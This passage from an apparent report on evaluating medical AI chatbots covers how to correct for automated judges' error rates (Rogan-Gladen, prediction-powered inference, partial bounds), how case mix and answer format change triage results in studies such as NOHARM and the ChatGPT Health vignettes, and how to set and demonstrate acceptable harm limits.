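A judge can also rate an answer's safety without a rubric. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had 12 physicians grade the risk in 840 model-written texts. Only 135 were answers to medication questions, and most of the others were summaries, simplified reports and translations. GPT-4o, now long out of date, flagged 83.5% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe (its sensitivity) and passed 86.1% of those they considered safe (its specificity).

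Aali and colleagues then used a method called MedVAL to train judges without physician labels. One model writes texts with errors of a requested severity, and another rates them. The judges train only on examples where the rating matches the requested severity. MedVAL raised the average F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts from 66% to 83%, largely by improving weak models. For GPT-4o, it raised specificity to 90.6% but lowered sensitivity to 79.2%. That change is bad for a safety check, where missing a dangerous answer usually matters more than raising a false alarm.

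On 90 texts that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five F1 points. The comparison was fair to the physician because the physician's own grade counted towards the majority used as the reference. But 90 texts across six tasks is a small sample, and only about 15 of them were medication answers.

*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models as judges of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Three people with clinical or public health training had rated each answer, and the median rating served as the reference.

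| Quality | Accuracy of the five judges |
|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 95% to 99% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 93% to 97% |
| Missing content | 13% to 89% |
| Extent of possible harm | 41% to 91% |
| Likelihood of possible harm | 57% to 93% |
| Empathy | 30% to 61% |

The high figures are less reassuring because nearly all the answers had the same label on some qualities. Diekmann and colleagues warn that it's impossible to tell from such data whether a judge would notice a problem. Two of the judges, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, have exactly the same accuracy on all eight qualities, which would happen if both gave almost every answer the most common label. For scientific consensus, there is some evidence that the judges do notice problems. When the researchers added 35 plausible but false answers, the judges had trouble with only one, which blamed unpasteurised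 milk for a disease that doesn't spread through dairy products. The researchers ran no such test for harm or missing content.

### What judges are good for

Evaluators still have good reasons to use automated judges. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians took 239 seconds to rate an answer, so rating 5,000 answers once would take 332 hours. Farrow and colleagues spent $723 to grade more than 6,000 pairs automatically.

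An automated judge is also fairly consistent. When GPT-4.1 graded 1,921 of the pairs again on another day, 86.9% had the same outcome. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and an evaluator can rerun it whenever a developer changes the system, while a panel of clinicians can't reconvene for every update.

An automated judge can detect a change in harm after a model update without grading every answer correctly. If it misses half of the harmful answers both before and after the update, an increase in harm still produces more flags. This works only if the evaluator keeps the same version of the judge and the update doesn't make errors easier or harder to spot. The difference between o3 and OpenBioLLM suggests that an update can change how easy errors are to spot. A judge is therefore best used to signal when clinicians should review the model again. To estimate the harm rate itself, evaluators need to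 know how often the judge is wrong.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose 6% of a system's answers are harmful and a judge has GPT-4o's original sensitivity (83.5%) and specificity (86.1%). It would correctly flag $0.835 \times 6\% = 5.0\%$ of all answers. It would also flag 13.9% of the harmless ones, or another 13.1% of all answers. The estimated harm rate would be about 18%, three times the true rate. False alarms made up a much smaller share of the flags in Aali and colleagues' study because more than half of their texts were unsafe.

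If we know the judge's sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, we can work backwards. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful answers and $p$ the share that the judge flags. Flags come from harmful answers that the judge catches and harmless ones that it mistakes for harmful:

$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

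With $p = 0.181$, the corrected estimate is $0.042 / 0.696 = 0.06$, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and epidemiologists have since used it to estimate how many people had COVID-19. The correction fails if $Se + Sp = 1$, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless answers equally often.

Evaluators have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have checked, then assume that both hold elsewhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity from 70 pairs of comments on scientific papers and its specificity from 94, then used these estimates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 were of a kind missing from the checked sample, and the paper calls the assumption plausible but untested. A medical evaluator who has measured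 a judge's sensitivity on one chatbot's answers should measure it again for another chatbot's.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. Let $Y$ be 1 if clinicians consider an answer harmful and 0 if they don't, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The true harm rate is the average of $Y$, which we can write as

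$$\text{mean}(Y) = \text{mean}(\hat{Y}) - \text{mean}(\hat{Y} - Y)$$

A large set of answers that only the judge has graded gives the average verdict. A small set that clinicians have also checked gives the average error. Each missed harmful answer contributes −1 to the error and each false alarm contributes +1, so with $m$ checked answers the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = p + \frac{\text{missed} - \text{false alarms}}{m}$$

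This gives the correct result on average, however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the checked answers are a random sample from the same source as the unchecked ones.

Suppose a judge flags 4% of 5,000 answers as harmful. Clinicians check another 300, drawn at random from the same source, and find that the judge missed 9 harmful answers and raised 3 false alarms. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = 0.04 + \frac{9 - 3}{300} = 0.06$$

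The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for its square with two parts, one for the $n = 5{,}000$ verdicts and one for the 300 checks:

$$SE^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{m}$$

The judge made 12 errors in 300, and their average is −0.02, so their variance is $0.04 - 0.02^2 = 0.0396$. The result is

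$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0384}{5000} + \frac{0.0396}{300}} = 0.0118$$

or about 1.2 percentage points.

To compare this with other methods, assume that the judge also flagged 4% of the checked answers, which is 12 of the 300. The full table is then:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians say harmful | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Clinicians say harmless | 3 | 279 | 282 |
| **Total** | **12** | **288** | **300** |

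The judge's sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 98.9%.

| Method | Estimated harm rate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 4% | 0.3 |
| Clinicians' 300 verdicts alone | 6% | 1.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 6% | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6% | 1.2 |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | 6% | 1.1 |

The uncorrected judge looks the most precise, with a 95% interval of only about 3.5% to 4.5%, but its estimate is wrong. Rogan and Gladen's correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because it relies on a sensitivity estimated from just 18 harmful answers. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. The last row uses PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts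 are less informative.

The judge's 5,000 verdicts reduce the standard error only from 1.4 to 1.2 points. Clinicians could get the same precision without a judge by checking about 100 more answers. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would reduce the standard error only to 1.15 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how often the judge is wrong, which only clinicians can determine. When harm is rare and the judge misses much of it, the judge's errors vary almost as much as harm itself.

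A judge helps much more with common faults. Suppose half of all answers fail to ask how far along a pregnancy is, and the judge again makes 12 errors in 300, six missed faults and six false alarms. Clinicians' 300 verdicts alone would give a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and adding the judge would reduce it to 1.4. Without the judge, clinicians would have to check more than 1,300 answers to get the same precision.

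The checked sample also has to include answers that the judge passed. Diekmann and colleagues suggest using judges as a first filter, with experts reviewing the answers the judges flag. In the example, experts who reviewed only the flagged answers would confirm about three-quarters of them. They would put the harm rate at 3%, half its true value, because they would never see the harmful answers that the judge had passed.

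Rogan and Gladen's method is still useful when the checked sample isn't random. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on it because its assumptions can hold even when the checked answers differ from the rest. If evaluators deliberately fill the checked sample with harmful answers, the judge's average error changes, which breaks simple prediction-powered inference. The judge's sensitivity and specificity may stay the same, though, if the added cases are no harder to judge than ordinary ones.

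### With no expert labels at all

If an automated judge flags 4% of answers as harmful and there are no expert labels, the true harm rate could be almost anything, because the judge could be missing any number of harmful answers. Evaluators can narrow the range by making assumptions about how the judge's weak labels relate to the truth. This approach, called partial identification, gives the range of harm rates that fit the data and the assumptions rather than a single estimate.

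*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) does this with Fréchet bounds. If one event happens in a share $a$ of cases and another in a share $b$, they happen together in at least $a + b - 1$ of cases (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$.

Suppose we test a safety filter on weakly labeled answers, 10% of them labeled "harmful" and the rest "harmless". We assume that 80% of the answers labeled "harmful" are really harmful, as are 5% of those labeled "harmless". The filter blocks 90% of the answers labeled "harmful" and 2% of those labeled "harmless".

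| Weak label | Share of answers | Really harmful | Blocked | Harmful and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 80% | 90% | 70% to 80% |
| Harmless | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0% to 2% |

Overall, $0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 12.5\%$ of answers are harmful. The filter correctly blocks at least $0.1 \times 0.70 = 7\%$ of all answers and at most $0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 9.8\%$, so its sensitivity is between 56% and 78%. By the same method, its accuracy is between 90.7% and 96.3%. This range is much narrower because most answers are harmless and easy to get right.

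These bounds could be enough to reject a filter, for instance if a hospital requires it to catch 90% of harmful answers. They can't establish that a filter is safe unless the 80% and 5% figures are correct. Without experts, those figures have to come from a model like Snorkel's, which relies on agreement between labelling rules. If all the rules miss the same warning, the 5% will be too low and the true sensitivity could lie outside the range.

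## Do test scores hold up on real questions and real users?

Correcting for a judge's errors gives a better estimate of how often a system gives harmful answers to one set of questions. A hospital wants to know how often the system will give harmful answers to its own patients' questions, so it also has to look at how researchers put the set together.

### Drawing a clinical sample

The system's intended use determines the population of questions from which a clinical sample is drawn. For a maternity helpline, the population could be every question that women send in over a year. Evaluators can take all the questions from a stated period (consecutive sampling) or draw some of the year's questions at random. Both methods keep evaluators from choosing the questions that look interesting. A consecutive sample is easier to collect, but one from January will include more questions about coughs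 than one from July.

Some studies use all the available records rather than a sample. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on every eligible case among 39,375 patients at a university emergency department. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers all 116,890 sessions completed over 28 weeks on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The second study still leaves out people who quit partway through, who may differ from those who finished.

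A real sample also includes questions with no good direct answer. A woman may ask about a painkiller without saying she is pregnant, or someone may ask whether a rash is serious without describing it. The system should ask for more information, correct a false assumption or abstain. Researchers often remove such questions because experts can't easily agree on the right answer. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues chose consultations with enough detail and added facts where some were missing. Agnoli and colleagues, who tested Google's AI Overviews, dropped questions that were too unspecific to answer. Both decisions are reasonable, but they leave few natural cases for testing whether a system abstains when it should.

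### The mix of cases

Suppose a system gives harmful advice in 20% of emergencies, 5% of urgent cases and 1% of routine ones. The table uses invented numbers to show its overall harm rate in three settings, with 1,000 cases in each.

| Setting | Emergencies | Urgent | Routine | Harmful answers | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 300 | 300 | 400 | 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 | 7.9% |
| Hospital advice line | 100 | 200 | 700 | 20 + 10 + 7 = 37 | 3.7% |
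| Consumer app | 20 | 80 | 900 | 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 | 1.7% |

The system fails in one out of five emergencies in every row, but a buyer could not tell this from the 1.7% figure alone.

The mix of urgency levels can also change which system looks better. Suppose a second system causes harm in 5% of emergencies, 5% of urgent cases and 3% of routine ones. Its overall rate on the test set is 4.2%, compared with 7.9% for the first system. On the consumer app, its rate is 3.2%, nearly twice the first system's, even though it fails in only one of the 20 emergencies and the first system fails in four. Evaluators should therefore report the rate for each level of urgency. They can then include as many emergencies as they like and weight the results by how common each level is in real use.

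Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time. But 25 of its 50 invented patients needed to go to an emergency department immediately, so a program that sent everyone there would have scored 50%.

### Specialists rate the harm

NOHARM comes closer to a clinical sample than most benchmarks. Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. Three physicians picked 149 detailed, clinically significant cases from random samples of these. They rewrote each one, changing ages, laboratory values and other incidental details so that nobody could identify the patient. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and in 61% of them they adjusted the recommendations slightly or filled in missing facts. The final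 100 cases include ten from each of ten specialties, regardless of how many real consultations each specialty gets.

The questions come from practice, but not in the proportions found there. Wu and colleagues say their harm rates describe the selected cases and shouldn't be read as rates of clinical events.

They scored harm in four steps:

1. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians and models merged the 17,278 proposals into 4,249.
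2. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that leaving the action out could harm the patient, and a rating of 3 or less means that doing it could.
3. The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity. A 1 or a 9 is severe, but only if all three physicians rated the harm as severe. Otherwise the action drops to moderate.
4. An automated judge matched each system's written advice to the list of actions. Its average kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians.

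In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and giving other drugs to reduce the risk.

Most severe errors were omissions, which the scoring may judge too harshly. The judge often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The scoring is lenient in other ways, because requiring unanimity lowers the number of severe errors and the list probably leaves out any action that none of the eight models suggested.

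The four clinical tools that retrieve documents made the fewest severe errors, with no significant differences among them. Asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, presumably because the makers of those tools had already tuned the instructions. A hospital that compares products with a single prompt could therefore disadvantage some of them.

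### When people do the typing

NOHARM gives each model a tidy, doctor-written summary. An Oxford-led team, Bean and colleagues, tested what happens when members of the public describe the problem. According to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the researchers gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use either a chatbot or their usual resources.

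*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports a study with 1,298 participants. On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, was also wrong most of the time.

UCSF CODEX attributes the drop to both users and models. Users left out information or misunderstood the reply, while the models gave too much weight to a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms. A test that supplies all the facts and scores the answer automatically would miss nearly all of these problems.

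The 34.5% comes from people acting out scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how people who are really ill would do. Real patients might do better because they can notice new symptoms and have more reason to read the answer carefully, or worse because they are frightened or in pain. But a fall of at least 60 points is too large to dismiss as an effect of role-playing.

Part of the problem is how models ask questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had models and resident physicians question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns each. The residents found the diagnosis in 48% of cases, after an average of seven turns. The models, which included GPT-4o, found it in 27%, after an average of twelve. Because the patient was simulated, user confusion can't explain the gap, although a simulated patient may suit doctors better than models.

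Doctors also don't get the full benefit of a model's advice. In the randomised part of NOHARM, physicians wrote some treatment plans without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Even with AI help, they scored lower than leading models did without a doctor. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved. When doctors used the AI, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages.

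Even correct advice may not change what people do. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. The researchers wrote each of 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms, which gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960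 responses.

Three physicians set the right level of care independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. Half of the vignettes had one correct level:

| Correct level | Vignettes | ChatGPT Health chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

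ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

Those 64 responses cover just two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma attacks account for 28 of the 33 failures. After a peer reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, the researchers added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to the added cases. Pooling the two sets lowers the under-triage rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%, only because the mix of emergencies is different.

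It's unclear which mix is more realistic. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, another reviewer objected that people in a true emergency usually call an ambulance, which would make emergencies rarer among the chatbot's users. But the emergencies that lead people to call an ambulance are presumably mostly obvious ones, such as a stroke. Someone with asthma who can still speak in full sentences may ask a chatbot first. If so, the harder set is the better guide.

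### Do vignettes make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous?

Ramaswamy and colleagues think results are probably worse in real use than in their test, because their vignettes were complete and well organised, while real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice. The Oxford-led study supports this.

OpenAI thinks the test was unfair. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the study required a recommendation after one message. The prompt told the model to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask for more information.

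Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic versions of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the original prompt and three alternatives with the same medical facts. Two automated judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

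| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might say it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might say it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes between formats, but the error rate on the four emergency vignettes triples from the best format to the worst. The free-text answers in the third row score as badly as ChatGPT Health's, but the judges scored every answer they marked down as C, "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The four-level scale has no option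 for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and C, and they chose C.

A physician on the team judged two such answers safe and appropriate. That physician also disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma case, on which all six models did badly in every format. Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients. Either the models share a weakness in assessing asthma, or the original three physicians rated the case as too urgent. A larger panel would be needed to find out which.

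Models sometimes look better when they write freely. With a different asthma case, three models picked the multiple-choice option for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs but recommended it in all 25 when they answered in their own words.

The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The replication doesn't show that the product is safe, though, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested several companies' underlying models and not ChatGPT Health. It also didn't test the conversations that OpenAI says matter. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and nobody supplied a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

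Another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings is less open to these objections because nobody had to convert a written answer into a single letter. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who are thinking about suicide, but it showed the banner for only 4 of 14 vignettes. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

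### The same models in six set-ups

A score can also change when the user and the question stay the same. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious mismanagement, and a second radiologist relabelled the whole set without seeing the first one's labels. Every model answered every question in six set-ups. The table shows averages for five of these set-ups, and the last column is the share of wrong answers that were high-risk.

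| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |

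In the sixth set-up, the researchers filled the model's context with as much retrieved text as it could hold. This took 50% longer than asking the question alone and raised accuracy by only half a point.

Across the table, safety mostly follows accuracy, and the high-risk share of wrong answers stays between 40% and 47%. The divergence between the two that the paper's title describes appears in the last two rows, where the multi-step search produced more correct answers than the single search but also more high-risk errors. The difference in high-risk errors is only 0.7 points, or between one and two questions per model. Dangerous overconfidence, in which a model keeps choosing the same harmful option when asked repeatedly, also rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

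Wind and colleagues also report that the set-up explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. Part of that difference comes from including explanations written by someone who knew the answer, which no real product can supply. Without those explanations, neither kind of search came close to the same result.

When the models were given only the question, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions account for at least a third of all high-risk errors in that set-up, so a test that happened to omit them would have made the models look much safer.

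Retrieval helped little in Wind and colleagues' study, while the clinical retrieval tools did best on NOHARM. These results don't necessarily conflict. Wind and colleagues used models that a hospital can run itself and searched a single reference site, Radiopaedia, while the makers of the clinical tools have tuned whole products for medical advice.

### AI Overviews and their sources

Google's AI Overviews also retrieve documents, and users see the overviews whether or not they asked for an AI answer. Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench to Google on 16–18 September 2026, and Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

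The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points on the physicians' rubrics. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), and most of the lost accuracy points were also for missing content. Omission was the main problem, as in NOHARM. The overviews did well on emergencies, referring people with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 relevant questions.

A general check for errors was not strict enough. GPT-4.1 graded 93.4% of overviews as containing no factually incorrect information, but 28% of those overviews made a claim that physicians had specifically warned against for that question.

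After correcting for their classifier's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that a cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an interval from 45% to 69%. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages advised. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those with no sources scored about the same as the rest. Google may be generating the answers largely from its model's training and adding the pages afterwards, though the study can't confirm this.

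The test is probably somewhat harsh, because HealthBench questions are longer than ordinary searches and physicians wrote the rubrics for chatbots, which can give longer answers. But Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions held when they looked only at the shorter questions.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

OpenAI said the Oxford-led study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The main studies did test systems of very different ages.

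| Study | Questions | Right answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Clinically sampled, then selected and rewritten | Experts, applied by an automated judge | Models up to GPT-5.5 and four clinical tools, spring 2026 |
| Oxford-led study | Constructed, with real users | Experts | An older ChatGPT and other chatbots |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Constructed | Experts | ChatGPT Health with GPT-5-mini, January 2026 |
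| Wind and colleagues | Constructed | Experts | 34 models that run locally, including DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Constructed | Experts, applied by an automated judge | Google's AI Overviews, September 2026 |

Newer models are not reliably better on vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes three generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency for 42.0% of the 112 vignettes, GPT-5 for 45.5% and GPT-5.4 for 42.9%. All three recognised all 28 emergencies, so their errors were on the less urgent cases, where GPT-4o had left newer models plenty of room to improve.

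More recent models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems:

| Model | Under-triage, all 150 responses | Under-triage, 50 high-risk responses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

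The best of these is much better than the headline figure for ChatGPT Health, but the cases are different and ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is only four responses. The table also shows the effect of case mix in real data. A third of the responses were to high-risk cases, and the overall rate would be even lower in a population with few such cases.

The gap between models and their users is harder to judge because nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford-led study with 2026 models. The nearest evidence is the NOHARM trial, in which doctors failed to use much of what GPT-5.4 told them. Patients could well find it harder than doctors to tell which parts of an answer matter. A better model could help by asking for missing facts and putting the most urgent advice first, but a higher score on complete vignettes doesn't show that it does either.

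*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger experiment with real users. Researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people using the Fitbit app to one of five versions of an AI symptom checker, some of which were instructed to ask follow-up questions. Clinicians then assessed the suggested diagnoses. The experiment can test whether asking more questions leads to better diagnoses, but not whether using an AI helps people make better decisions, because every participant used one.

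## How low must the harm rate be, and how many cases show it?

To decide whether a harm rate is acceptable, a hospital has to compare it with something, and the choice of comparison can change the decision. Suppose a system gives advice that could cause severe harm on 6% of questions. In the table, 37% is the rate for doing nothing in the NOHARM cases, and the other rates are invented.

| Compared with | Rate of potential severe harm | Verdict on a system at 6% |
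|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit | 1% | Fails |
| The consensus of a panel of doctors | 2% | Fails |
| The median clinician | 8% | Passes |
| A search engine | 15% | Passes |
| No advice at all | 37% | Passes |

If the limit on the harm rate is fixed, nobody can make it easier to meet by comparing the system with a weak competitor. But someone has to choose the limit, and a strict one can rule out a system that is safer than what patients have now.

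A panel's consensus represents the good care patients hope for, but few get it, because a panel has several doctors and plenty of time. The median clinician is closer to the care they do get. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering both standards and is unsure whether to use generalists or specialists. One objection to using the median clinician is that a single system can repeat the same mistake with every patient who asks, whereas a thousand doctors make different mistakes.

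For a consumer chatbot, the realistic alternative is often a search engine, though that comparison is less clear now that Google puts an AI answer above most health searches. The case for comparing with no care is strongest where patients can't get an appointment. Wu and colleagues point out that access to specialists is limited in many areas and that the status quo also does harm. But even the worst model beat doing nothing, so comparing with no care can't separate good systems from bad ones. It also assumes that the system replaces no care, which is wrong if some people ask a chatbot instead of calling their doctor.

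The best comparator is probably what users would do without the system, along with a fixed limit on severe harm in case that alternative is bad.

### Severity and probability

The main risk standard for medical devices doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk either. ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes how manufacturers should identify, estimate and control risks. The American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), has the same text. The standard defines two components of risk, the probability of harm and its severity, and requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk.

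The official guidance, from ISO (2020), separates a fault from the harm it may cause. A fault can start a sequence of events that exposes someone to a hazard, and the exposure may or may not injure them:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the probability of the exposure and $P_2$ is the probability that the exposure leads to harm. Suppose a system wrongly approves ibuprofen for 2% of women who ask about it late in pregnancy, and half of those women take it. Then $P_1$ is 1%, and $P_2$ depends on how often the drug injures the baby. Grading the system's answers measures the 2% error rate, but not how many women follow the advice or how often the drug causes injury.

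Software faults are systematic, meaning that they cause a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs and otherwise stay hidden. There is no agreed method for estimating how often that will happen, so ISO advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing such faults. Where manufacturers can't estimate a probability, they can judge the risk by its severity alone. For a question-answering system, a random sample of real questions partly solves this problem, because it shows how often patients type something that triggers a bad answer.

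ISO (2026) published separate guidance on machine learning in June 2026, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Makers of medical chatbots therefore have only the general documents.

Some evaluators combine severity and frequency into one score. Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 in their main score. They chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, so the weights don't measure how much worse a severe injury is for a patient. In a simple weighted total, a system could make 24 fewer mild errors and one more severe error without changing its score, so it's safer to give severe harm its own limit.

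The harm count should also include needless referrals. Otherwise, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by sending everyone to hospital. In a simplified NOHARM example, the inappropriate or harmful actions include sending a patient with an uncomplicated urinary infection to the emergency room. The raters had instructions to ignore costs and consider only medical harm to the patient, which unnecessary tests and treatment can cause. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider the risks that their safety measures create.

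### What zero harmful answers can show

Suppose clinicians check $n$ answers and find none harmful. If the true harm rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. If no answers are harmful, 300 cases support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

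A zero-failure test is cheap, but it rejects many systems that meet the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of no harmful answers in 300 is only $0.995^{300} = 22\%$. A larger test can allow a few failures and still show that the rate is below 1%:

| Questions | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing, true rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
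| 300 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 475 | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| 1,050 | 5 | 57% | over 99% |
| 1,700 | 10 | 76% | over 99% |

These limits come from the exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which also works when there are some failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to harmful outputs from language models.

Kan found no unsupported claims among 306, which gives an upper bound of 0.98% by the rule of three. Kan's own figure of 1.24% is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. Kan also tried bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, but the interval ran from 0 to 0 because any sample drawn from 306 zeros contains only zeros.

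### Harms that the labels miss

The 1.24% is a bound on what the labels can detect. If they catch a share $s$ of the true harms, the detected rate is $s \times p$, and the bound on the true rate is

$$p \le \frac{1.24\%}{s}$$

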